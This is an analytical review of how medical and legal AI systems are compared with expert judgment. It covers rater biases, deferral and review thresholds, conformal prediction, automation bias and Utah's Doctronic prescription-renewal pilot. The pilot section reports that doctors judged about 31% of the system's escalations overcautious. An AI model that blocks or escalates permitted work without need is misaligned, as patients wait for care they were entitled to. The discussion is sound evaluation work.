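Kim and colleagues combine the first two rows and conclude that none of the 17 alarms was a real error. But the middle row contains readings where the physician thought the agent had also gone too far. The first physician graded lower than the agent in 10 of the 17 cases.

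The physicians did not see each other's grades, but they saw the original clinicians' grades and the agent's full reasoning. The reasoning may have alerted the physicians to facts that the clinicians had missed, since most of the clinicians had a median grading time of under half a minute. It may also have persuaded the physicians to accept a weak case. Asking the physicians to grade each reading before and after seeing the reasoning would help separate these explanations.

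The choice of cases also favoured the agent. In nine of the 17, the majority had chosen the lowest grade, so any change could only be upward, toward the agent's grade. Clinicians often change their own grades, so some of the nine were likely to rise anyway. But chance alone is unlikely to explain why neither physician gave the lowest grade to any of them.

Nobody re-graded the 38 readings that the agent rated as less severe than the majority did, although these are the cases where it might leave a sick patient without help. The published counts imply that it rated two of them at least two levels below the majority. AnsibleHealth, which developed the agent, funded the study, and all the authors list it as an affiliation. The results are reasonable evidence that the agent's alarms often had a medical basis, but they can't show how often it was right across all its disagreements with clinicians.

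### Kenyan clinicians against five models

*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, with medical graduates, most of whom had less than a year's experience. Both groups answered short cases that nurses in Kenya had written from their work. Six family physicians, working in pairs, rated the answers to 507 cases from 1 to 5 without being told who had written each answer.

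| Quality (5 is best) | Clinicians | Range for the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Follows medical guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25–4.72 |
| Omits nothing critical | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |
| Limits the extent of possible harm | 3.16 | 4.29–4.68 |
| Avoids unnecessary content | 4.28 | 4.25–4.35 |

These gaps are large, but the clinicians and the models had different instructions. The clinicians wrote by hand, as if advising a nurse, and their median answer was 100 words. The models were prompted to act as a professor of primary healthcare and use local guidelines, and their median answers ranged from 377 to 1,015 words. A doctor who assumes that a nurse will check a patient's temperature may not mention it, and a rater could count this as an omission. Mwaniki and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks were not equivalent and that length and structure may have revealed which answers came from models.

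The raters often disagreed, with weighted kappas from 0.07 to 0.55 for the clinicians' answers and from −0.10 to 0.40 for the models'. When two scores differed by one point, the study used the lower one. This can lower a score by at most half a point compared with averaging, so it can't explain most of the gap.

The ratings also don't show how often the clinician and the model recommended different treatments, or who was right when they did. A short answer with the right drug could score below a long answer with the same drug.

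### Do raters reward length?

Clinicians seem to value detail. In *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), clinicians asked their own medical questions and chose between answers from two models. The preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the rejected ones. Clinicians gave reasons for 153 of their choices, citing depth and detail in about a third and accuracy in about a fifth.

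Once Wu and colleagues controlled for formatting and for which model wrote the answer, length was no longer a significant predictor, although bold text and lists still were. This is weaker evidence against a length bias than it seems, because if one model always writes long answers and clinicians prefer them for their length, the analysis may attribute that preference to the model's quality.

The link between length and score is clearer with automated judges. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places in the models' rankings on one set of medical questions, even among answers to the same question. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tested this more directly by asking two models for concise, default or detailed answers. Scores rose with length, though each model's knowledge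 stayed the same. The detailed answers may have been more useful, but a clinic that compares a detailed model with a terse doctor can't treat the difference in scores as a difference in knowledge.

The Kenyan results suggest that length matters less beyond a certain point. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the longest answers, nearly three times the length of DeepSeek-R1's, but o3 had the highest average rating on most qualities. We still can't tell how much of the rating gap between the clinicians' 100-word answers and DeepSeek-R1's 377-word answers comes from better decisions. Researchers could find out by cutting the models' answers to 100 words, or by asking raters to judge only the diagnosis and treatment.

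Models do better than experts in some of these comparisons and worse in others. In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes*, three clinicians who didn't know the source rated a model's advice 4.37 out of 5 and other clinicians' advice 3.58. But in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, which used real questions about drug treatment, mostly from physicians, ChatGPT's answers were three to eight times as likely as physicians' to contain factual errors. Patients in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages* rated physicians and a chatbot as similarly complete and trustworthy on patient education, but strongly preferred the physicians on medical decisions.

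### Later tests and patient outcomes

The study in Nigeria compared ratings with other evidence about the same patients. Community health workers wrote a care plan for each patient, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic examined each patient independently and later rated both plans. For 59 patients, academic physicians also rated the plans from the written notes. The study compares health workers with and without a model's help, not a model with an expert.

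The academic physicians found errors less often in the assisted plans, by 16 percentage points. The physicians who had examined the same patients found a drop of only 4 points, which could be due to chance. The academics may have been more expert, or the on-site physicians may have known things that weren't in the notes. Much of the difference came from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the academics saw more benefit in the extra care the model recommended than the on-site physicians did.

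Laboratory results gave little support to the model's advice. Abaluck and colleagues had patients with relevant symptoms tested for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia, whether or not anyone had ordered the tests. The model's advice led health workers to add 15 urine tests and 27 anaemia tests, and only one of each was positive. It also led them to drop 31 malaria tests, one of which would have been positive. The share of patients who would have received the wrong treatment for these conditions barely changed.

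A larger trial in Kenya, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured patient outcomes. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers (practitioners with a three-year diploma) to work with or without advice from GPT-4o. A panel of family physicians rated the assisted officers' notes higher, and the odds of a better rating for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. An earlier study at the same clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with a similar tool.

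The panel also reviewed 1,000 cases in which the model had issued a red alert, which marks a critical problem in what the officer had entered. The physicians rated 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers fully followed the advice in only 20% of cases, and the physicians judged the officers' decisions on whether to follow it unjustified in 72%. By this measure, the model was usually right when its output conflicted with a clinician's judgment.

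Yet treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the assisted group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the 95% interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. The panel may still have been right about which decisions were better, since most patients in primary care recover even after a mediocre decision. But the trial gives no firm evidence that the panel's preferred decisions improved patients' health.

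Outcomes are also an imperfect way to judge a single disagreement. A good decision can turn out badly, and nobody sees what would have happened if the clinic had sent the other reply. A later test avoids the second problem if every patient gets it, as in Nigeria. In the urinary case, the clinic could test a urine sample whenever the model and the doctor disagreed. The result would show whether the usual antibiotic could have worked, whichever reply the clinic sent.

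### Legal answers

Law has only partial equivalents of these studies. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models took a Polish exam for members of the National Board of Appeal, and both a human committee and GPT-4o marked the answers. Their marks were similar on style but differed greatly on legal substance. The committee found many weaknesses that GPT-4o missed, which is a reason not to replace human adjudicators with such a model.

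But exam marks are also expert opinions, and they don't show who would be right about a client's case. *SoK* (2026), a review of how researchers grade open-ended legal answers, found that studies measure agreement with different kinds of reference and often validate their graders poorly. A court's decision can sometimes provide a later check, for example on whether a claim was filed too late.

### When the adjudicators disagree

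Suppose two adjudicators each choose the better reply in 100 disagreements between the model and the doctor. Both choose the model's reply in 45 cases and the doctor's in 25, and they split on the other 30. If a third adjudicator divides the split cases evenly, the final result is 60 to 40 in the model's favour, but 30 of those verdicts depended on one person's vote. It would be more accurate to report that the doctor's reply was better in 25 to 55 cases, assuming the adjudicators were right whenever they agreed.

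The clinic may still be able to tell which side is better overall. If adjudicators make random mistakes in 20% of cases, a true result of 70 to 30 will appear as 62 to 38 on average. Random mistakes shrink the lead, so with enough cases a clear lead is still good evidence. But if adjudicators all prefer long answers, or the side they work for, they can create a lead where none exists, and adding more adjudicators with the same preference won't remove it.

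When the adjudicators disagree, they should explain their choices, since one of them may have overlooked a fact that would settle the case. If they agree on the facts but follow different guidelines, the clinic should record the standard as unsettled and not count the case as an error by either the doctor or the model.

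## How should the cause of a divergence change what the model is allowed to do?

Once a clinic knows why its model and its doctors differ on a type of message, and roughly how often each is right, it can decide what the model may do with the next message of that type. Depending on the cause of the divergence, the best choice may be to let the model send its reply on its own, pass the message to a doctor or ask the patient a question.

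### When is review worth its cost?

Suppose a wrong reply does 100 units of harm, a doctor's review costs 2 units, and her reply is wrong 3% of the time. The model should act alone only if:

model's error rate × harm < cost of review + reviewer's error rate × harm

The right-hand side is 2 + 0.03 × 100 = 5 units, so the model's error rate must be below 5%. In general, the limit is the reviewer's error rate plus the cost of review divided by the harm. The limit would be 23% if a wrong reply did 10 units of harm, and 3.2% if it did 1,000 units, which is barely above the doctor's error rate of 3%.

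*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces such rules to Chow (1970), who weighed the cost of an error against the cost of declining to answer. Some versions leave out the reviewer's mistakes, such as the one in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026), which lets a model decide a legal case if its error probability is at most the cost of review divided by the cost of an error. That rule would set the clinic's limit at 2%. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) points out that a fixed cost for declining is correct only if the next decision maker's expected loss is the same in every case. A clinic should not assume that it is, because doctors find some messages harder than others.

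The limit also has to be applied to the model's error rate on messages like the one at hand. A model that is wrong on 4% of all messages meets the limit on average, but it might be wrong on 1% of ordinary messages and 31% of unusual ones, which make up a tenth of the total. Sending only the unusual messages to a doctor would then cost an average of 1.4 units per message, compared with 4 if the model handles everything and 5 if doctors do.

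### What each cause calls for

Review is only one of the possible responses, and for some causes it is a poor one.

| Cause | Response | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Pass the message to a doctor, give the model a source, or stop using it for such messages | The model misapplies the source |
| Missing information | Ask the patient or open the chart | The patient doesn't know the answer |
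| Unsettled standard | Present the options, or have an accountable body choose a policy | The policy hides a real choice from the patient |
| Expert variation | Accept any reply within the defensible range, or ask several doctors | One careless doctor widens the range |
| Expert error | Get a second opinion | The second doctor makes the same mistake |

When the model lacks knowledge, passing the message to a doctor works because she has that knowledge. Giving the model a source can also help, but often not enough. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave five models passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. On questions about skin cases published after the models' training, accuracy rose from 37.5% to 60.2% for Gemma 3 and from 77.1% to 80.5% for GPT-5. These figures cover only the 44% of questions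 for which the search found enough evidence. GPT-5 was still wrong on 19.5% of them, so a clinic with a 5% error limit would need a doctor to review its answers. If the model lacks a skill, such as calculating doses, the clinic should stop using it for messages that need that skill.

When two guidelines conflict, having the doctor on duty review the model's answer only replaces the model's choice of guideline with hers. The model could instead set out both options, with the reasons for each. If the clinic needs everyone to follow one guideline, a body that is accountable for the consequences should choose it. Demir (2026) similarly argues in *Commit or Abstain?* that the lawyer or firm using a legal research tool, not the vendor, should decide how much risk of a wrong citation to accept.

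When experts disagree with each other, a single reviewer gives only one of their opinions. Suppose 70% of doctors would ask for a culture, 30% would prescribe, and both replies are acceptable. If the model always drafts the culture reply and each reviewer substitutes their own preference, reviewers will change 30% of the drafts without improving any of them. If only the culture reply is right, a single reviewer will be wrong 30% of the time, and review will cost 32 units. A majority vote of three independent doctors would lower that cost only to about 28 units, so giving the doctors a clearer rule would probably help more than adding reviewers.

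### Asking before answering

Suppose the model sees only the patient's message and is wrong 20% of the time because it can't tell whether her last infection was resistant to the usual drug. If the model acts alone, the expected loss is 20 units. A doctor who also sees only the message might do no better, and the expected loss with the doctor's review would then be 22. If the doctor opens the chart, the expected loss falls to 5.

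Suppose the delay from asking the patient a question counts as 1 unit, and the model's error rate drops to 3% with the answer. If every patient can answer, the total is 4 units, so the model should ask and then reply alone. If half can't answer and their messages go to a doctor with the chart, the total is 1 + 1.5 + 2.5 = 5 units, and the clinic gains nothing by asking first.

A question is useful only if the answer improves the model's reply. In *Safe to Stop?*, Wu and Rus (2026) tested a small language model that diagnosed abdominal pain from hospital records and requested tests one at a time. It misdiagnosed 28.3% of patients when it had only the initial history and 34.3% after the full set of tests. A clinic should therefore measure the model's error rate with and without the answer to a question before adding that question.

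The clinic also cannot rely on the model to detect that something is missing. Demir gave six language models 5,314 questions about which legal holding a court had cited, and replaced the right holding with a wrong one in 1,670 of them. The models could choose "none of these", but they chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of the altered questions.

### A second opinion when the two differ

Suppose instead that the model has all the facts and is wrong on 8% of messages, so it is too unreliable to act alone. The doctor is wrong on 3%, her mistakes are unrelated to the model's, and each message has two possible replies. If she writes her reply without seeing the model's draft, their replies will differ on 10.5% of messages, and she will be wrong in about a quarter of those.

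A model that shouldn't answer patients alone can still be useful for catching doctors' mistakes. The clinic could send a second doctor only the messages on which the model and the first doctor differ. If the second doctor is also wrong 3% of the time, the total is about 2.8 units per message (2.2 for the two doctors' time and 0.6 for the remaining harm), compared with 5 for relying on the first doctor alone. Disputed messages are probably harder than average, but even if the second doctor got 20% of them wrong, the total would be about 4.6.

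### Selective answering

In *selective answering*, the model answers only when its uncertainty is below a threshold. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes the result by *coverage*, the share of questions the model answers, and *risk*, the share of those answers that are wrong. Both measures are needed because a model that withholds answers at random makes fewer total errors without improving any decision.

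The choice of method can greatly affect the error rate. In *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025), a small medical model answered 80% of cases on one task and got 13% of them wrong with the best method, compared with 59% when using the model's own option probabilities. Better selection of which cases to withhold can't explain the whole gap. With the option probabilities, at least 47% of the model's answers across all cases were wrong, so withholding a fifth of them, even if all were wrong, would leave an error rate of at least 34%. The best method must therefore also have changed some of the answers.

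Selective answering does not by itself guarantee a particular level of risk. A threshold that gave a 3% risk on past messages may give 6% on new ones. If the reference answers were disputed, the 3% measured only how often the model disagreed with whoever supplied them.

### Learning to defer

*Learning to defer* also accounts for who will receive the case. The system trains on cases that have both an expert's answer and the right answer, and learns where the expert does better than the model. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) distinguishes training the model and the deferral rule together from learning a rule for an existing model. The second approach suits a clinic that buys its model.

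The usual guarantee is *consistency*, which means that training approaches the best possible rule as the data grow without limit. Consistency does not bound the errors a clinic will see after training on a few hundred messages. *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the task becomes harder with several experts, because the system must also learn which of them to trust. *ConfTriage* (Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for rules based on the model's stated confidence, the calibration error limits the extra loss compared with the best rule. Its language model handled 76.5% of lung-nodule cases and passed the rest to a specialist image model.

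Disputed reference answers can distort the choice of expert. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes a system that picks the expert with the best record against ground-truth labels. If most of the doctors who supplied a clinic's labels follow the treat-at-once guideline, a doctor who follows the test-first guideline will look inaccurate even if she makes no mistakes, and the system will send her fewer messages.

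### What conformal prediction guarantees

*Conformal prediction* gives a set of possible answers and guarantees that the set contains the right one in at least a chosen share of cases. Stutz, Roy and colleagues describe the standard method in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023). For a 90% guarantee, the clinic could take 99 past messages with known right replies, note the probability the model gave each right reply, and find the tenth lowest. If that is 0.2, the set for a new message contains every reply with a probability of at least 0.2.

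The guarantee holds however poor the model is, as long as the old and new messages are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of arrival was equally likely. The guarantee can fail if a guideline changes after the clinic collects its 99 messages.

A clinic might let the model act alone whenever the set contains a single reply, but the 90% coverage rate applies to all the sets together. Suppose 50 of 100 messages get two-reply sets that always contain the right answer, and the other 50 get single-reply sets. All ten permitted misses could then fall among the single-reply sets, so 20% of the replies the model sends alone would be wrong.

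Newer methods control these errors more directly. *CRC-Router* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) limits the share of all cases in which a system accepts its own answer and is wrong. If that limit is 5% and the system accepts a fifth of cases, a quarter of the accepted answers could still be wrong. Wu and Rus instead test whether the error rate among accepted answers is low enough and whether the system answers a minimum share of cases. Their guarantee holds only if researchers fix the whole policy before they look at the test answers.

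If the "right" replies are chosen by majority vote, all these guarantees apply only to the majority's answer. When doctors split 70 to 30 in favor of the culture reply, a set containing only that reply includes the majority's answer but only 70% of the individual doctors' answers. Stutz and colleagues found this problem in skin diagnosis, where sets calibrated on voted labels to reach 72% coverage fell short by an average of 10% when checked against the experts' own labels.

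One proposal is to draw several labels for each case from the spread of expert opinion. Labels for the same patient are not exchangeable with those for a new patient, so the proven coverage drops from 90% to 80%. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) proposes a way to restore the 90%. Both guarantees concern only what experts would say, so neither protects against a mistake the experts share.

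### Error rates and the share of cases answered

The figures below come from 2026 tests, and those marked "about" are calculations from the published rates.

| Task and system | Error if it answers everything | Share answered | Error among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain, small language model (Wu and Rus) | 30.8% | 78.8% | 16.9% |
| Collapsed lung tissue on X-rays, image classifiers (Li and colleagues) | 17.0% | at most 87% | at least 4.5% |
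| Human rights cases, Claude Opus 4.8 (Saka) | about 23% | 50.6% | about 14% |
| The same, with scores for each fact combined | about 35% | 21.5% | about 22% |
| Human rights cases, tuned word-frequency model | about 14% | 14.0% | 3.2% |

Selective answering lowered the error rate in every row, but the results are less secure than they look. Wu and Rus had seen the test answers while developing their method, and the method met its targets in only 6 of 20 other splits of the development data. The coverage of about 91% that Li and colleagues report is an average over several findings. For collapsed lung tissue, their system must have withheld at least 13% of cases to reduce its accepted errors from 17.0% to 3.9% of all cases.

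Saka, who works for the legal AI company JudicialMind, concludes that combining the scores makes the language model safer, because unreviewed wrong decisions fall from 7.3% to 4.7% of all cases. But the combined system decides fewer than half as many cases, and a larger share of its decisions are wrong. The tuned system did much better, at 3.2%, but it did not use a language model and answered only one case in seven. Its errors also exceeded its limit in 46% of trials for the rarer outcome, a finding of no violation.

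In Demir's legal test, Gemini 3.8 Flash alone gave a wrong citation on 18.4% of questions and unnecessarily sent 3.0% for review. When the system accepted its answer only if a second, much cheaper model agreed, wrong citations fell to 9.4% and unnecessary reviews rose to 12.7%. By these figures, the second model is worth using if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as bad as an unnecessary review.

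These error rates don't measure what happens to the cases a model refers for human review. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) simulates review by assuming that every referred message gets the right answer, which it notes gives an upper bound on performance. *READY or Not* (2026) takes a better approach by testing human review as part of the system, including its reliability and cost.

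### Reviewers who trust the draft too much

A doctor who reads a wrong draft may approve it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-4o to 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Physicians whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73.3%, while the others scored 84.9%.

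Experience only partly protects experts from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong suggestions cut very experienced radiologists' accuracy on mammograms from 82.3% to 45.5%. The study made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong, so the effect of a real system could differ.

Chanda and colleagues asked 46 physicians questions about skin disease, then showed them a model's answer with its sources and let them change their own. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. When the model was wrong but a source seemed to support its answer, physicians who had been right kept their answer in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when no source seemed to support the model's answer.

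The same behaviour could harm a more accurate doctor. Overall, the physicians abandoned a right answer in 35% of cases where the model was wrong, and adopted the model's right answer in 64% of cases where they had been wrong. If the clinic's doctor switched answers at the same rates with a model that is wrong 8% of the time, her error rate would rise from 3% to about 4%, and review would cost 6 units instead of 5.

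One remedy is to have the doctor decide before she sees the draft. This reduces over-reliance, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), but review would then take more of her time. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 physicians received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 with planted errors. Those who also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic light based on ratings from three other models scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9), although the trial can't show which cue helped.

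Over-trust may also be less common in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable difference between notes by physicians who received a chatbot's report and notes by physicians who didn't. This is evidence that the physicians didn't copy the reports wholesale, but it doesn't show whether they would have caught a wrong one.

### Too many messages for the doctors

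Deferral can also give doctors more work than they can do. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite one documentation system that drafts notes for more than a million patient encounters a week. Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 messages a day and 200 exceed the 5% limit, but its doctors can read only 100. Each additional review then delays another patient, so the loss from that review is more than 2 units.

The clinic can raise the cost in the rule until the doctors can keep up with the queue. At 6 units, the limit becomes 9%. This reserves the doctors' time for the messages where they prevent the most harm, but replies with an error rate between 5% and 9% go out without a doctor reading them. If that is unacceptable, the clinic has to hire more doctors or use the model for fewer kinds of message.

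Knowing the cause can also shorten the queue. If 60 of the 200 messages are in it because two guidelines conflict, one policy decision could remove all 60. Doctors also may not need to read whole drafts. *CARE* (2026) flags individual sentences in medical summaries that may be false and points out facts that may be missing. In a preliminary study, reviewers covered more omissions without spending more time.

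The average workload can hide an uneven split between doctors. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* notes that a few experts are often the best choice for most cases, so a system that always picks the best doctor for each case may overload those few while their colleagues have time to spare.

### Errors that nobody flags

No threshold catches an error the model makes confidently. Comparing different models exposes some of these errors, as Hamidieh and colleagues found, but models also make some of the same mistakes. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), when four models from different families all agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on one mathematics test, but only 76.9% and 70.2% of the time on two harder tests, GPQA and MMLU-Pro.

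A separate model that checks the drafts can have the same weakness. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an evaluation of a paediatric system in which AI judges, asked for a pass or fail, passed 89% to 100% of the answers physicians had rated unsafe.

They recommend that clinicians review a random sample of unflagged cases without seeing the judge's verdict. If 1% of unflagged replies are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one error. The review won't stop most individual errors from reaching patients, but the clinic can use it to estimate the model's error rate on messages the model handles alone, and stop using the model for any type of message where that rate is above the limit.

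Clinicians will still miss the errors they share with the model. The clinic could find some of these errors by ordering a urine culture for a random sample of the patients the model would have treated without one.

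## How much agreement with experts is enough to let a model act alone?

A limit on a model's error rate is useful only if someone can show that the model meets it. Utah is trying to do this for prescription renewals. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic decides whether to renew a patient's prescription. Doctors check all of its renewals at first and fewer as evidence builds up. The main evidence is how often the doctors agree with the system.

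### What the system may do

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 for an initial 12 months. The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The approved list has about 190 drugs, including allergy tablets, antidepressants and blood thinners.

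A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against her pharmacy records in Surescripts, a database of dispensed drugs. She then answers questions about whether the drug is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in her health. If her answers fit the guidelines, the software approves the renewal. If they conflict or the case looks complicated, it passes the request to a doctor.

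The signed agreement sets out three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it goes to the pharmacy |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Accounts of these rules differ. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported in January that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the threshold was originally 250 prescriptions in total, and the state later changed it to 250 in each medication group. The approved list has at least nine classes. If these are the groups, doctors will check at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance, rather than 250, before the whole list reaches the second phase.

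The agreement names the rate at which doctors agree with the system as a benchmark for the first phase, but it doesn't set a minimum.

### The evidence before launch

Doctronic's application relied on the company's July 2025 study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor*. Two of its eight authors are the company's founders. According to the summary in the agreement, the system's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of visits, and its treatment plan "aligned" with the clinician's in 99.2%. Experts reviewed the visits where the system and the clinician gave different diagnoses, and judged the system better in 36.1% of them.

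These percentages imply that the diagnoses differed in 97 visits and that the system did better in 35 of those. In the other 62, the two tied or the clinician did better. The treatment plans failed to align in only four of the 500 visits, so the study counted the plans as aligned in at least 93 of the 97 visits where the diagnoses differed.

There may be good reasons for this, since a cold and mild flu can both be treated with rest and fluids. But two plans could also count as aligned because they share general advice, even if they differ on a drug or a test. The Cedars-Sinai study, which required the drugs, tests and referrals to match as well as the diagnosis, found agreement in 56.8% of visits. The two studies used different systems and patients, but much of the gap probably comes from their different definitions of agreement.

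Even 99.2% agreement by a strict measure in urgent care would be weak evidence about prescription renewals, because the tasks differ. An urgent care clinician has to work out what is wrong today, while a clinician renewing a prescription has to decide whether a drug the patient already takes is still safe and useful, which may depend on a blood test or a hospital stay since the last prescription.

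### The first five months

The state published results in May. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious.

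If we assume that doctors would have renewed the prescriptions they thought the system was overcautious about, 100 requests divide as follows:

| | Doctor would renew | Doctor would not renew yet |
|---|---|---|
| System recommends renewal | 65.5 | 6.5 |
| System escalates | 8.7 | 19.3 |

The system and the doctors agree on about 85 requests, and kappa is about 0.61. A program that approved every request would agree with the doctors on about 74, so the system clearly does better. But the 91% alone overstates how well the system selects requests to approve, because doctors would have approved most requests anyway.

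The reviewers judged recommendations that the system had already made, so they may have agreed in some cases because they trusted it too much. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that they worked for Doctronic and describes the sample as small. Neither news report gives the number of cases. If the 91% came from 100 recommended renewals, the true rate could plausibly be between about 84% and 95%.

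### What a second doctor adds

When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare reports that in 97% of cases, at least one of the two considered renewal appropriate based on what the system had gathered. This figure could not have been lower than the 91%, because no second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had approved.

Still, the two percentages allow a rough estimate of how often the doctors differ. The first doctor objected to 9% of the recommended renewals, and both doctors objected to 3%. If a second doctor had reviewed every recommended renewal and also objected to 9%, she would have objected to 6% that the first doctor approved, and the two would have differed on 12%. By this estimate, two doctors agree 88% of the time, slightly less often than they agree with the system.

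This fits the claim in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the state's Medical Licensing Board, that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other. But that standard is easy to meet, because the estimate covers only requests on which the system recommended renewal, and most doctors approved those. A system that always gives the majority's answer can therefore meet it, even if the few objections are the ones that matter.

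The objections seem to reflect something in the cases. If doctors objected at random, the second doctor would have objected to only 9% of the disputed renewals, but she objected to about a third of them. These figures imply a kappa between doctors of about 0.27, so much of the disagreement is still either variation between experts or an unsettled standard.

### Which causes can the figures separate?

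When a doctor asks for a laboratory result, the cause of the disagreement may be missing information. It may also be missing knowledge, if the system never learned that the drug calls for a blood test and so didn't ask about one. Or the standard may be unsettled, if some doctors would renew the drug without a recent test and others would not. The second doctor usually thought the extra information unnecessary, and in those cases expert variation or an unsettled standard is more likely.

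The agreement rate also misses errors caused by facts that neither the system nor the reviewer has seen. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists information that may be in a full health record but missing from a dispensing record. The patient may have developed kidney disease, which matters for the diabetes drug metformin. She may have become pregnant, or a hospital may have stopped a drug that still looks active in the pharmacy data. If the reviewing doctor sees only what the system gathered, both can approve the same dangerous renewal, and the case will count as agreement.

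The state could measure the effect of missing information by retrieving the full records for a random sample of approved renewals and asking different doctors to decide again. If they withdrew 5% of the approvals, missing information would be a larger problem than the published figures suggest. The state could also have two doctors independently review each case with and without the record, to separate the effect of the record from ordinary disagreement between doctors.

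Doctronic used a published medical risk scale to rate the cases in which its system and its doctors disagreed. It rated them between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. These ratings are reassuring, but they cover only disagreements, and the most dangerous errors may be those that the doctor approved.

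### No serious errors in 250 cases

Suppose doctors check 250 renewals and find no serious errors. If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)²⁵⁰. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 1.2%, the highest error rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a quick approximation of this limit.

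| Cases with no serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Serious errors per 100,000 renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 26,000 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The true rate may be far lower than these limits, but we can't establish that from the cases alone. The 1,250 patients in the first two phases would be enough to rule out an error rate of 1%, but not a rate of one serious error in every 1,000 renewals, which might be unacceptable if the error causes a major bleed. The expected-harm rule sets the tightest limits for the most dangerous drugs, so those drugs need the most cases.

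The limits also assume that doctors detect every serious error. If they detect only two thirds, finding none in 250 cases is compatible with a true rate of 1.8%. Repeat requests from the same patient also weaken the evidence. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. If the system has missed a patient's kidney disease, it may make the same mistake with each drug, so 250 prescriptions can provide less evidence than one prescription for each of 250 patients.

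Counting by medication group helps, but a group can include drugs with very different risks. The approved list puts the allergy drug cetirizine in the same class as prednisone, a steroid that can weaken bones and suppress the adrenal glands. If the classes serve as the groups, that class could reach 250 prescriptions with only ten for prednisone. Even if those ten had no errors, the error rate for prednisone could still be as high as 26%.

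Monthly sampling in the third phase is slow to reveal rare errors. Suppose the system handles 1,000 renewals and makes one serious error each month. A doctor who reviews a random 10% of renewals will come across one about every ten months, and a doctor who reviews 5% about every 20 months.

The system may also change during that time. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the requests it now escalates. But doctors thought most of the escalations were appropriate, and with a looser threshold the system may approve some of those too. Error-free cases from before the change would be weaker evidence about the new version.

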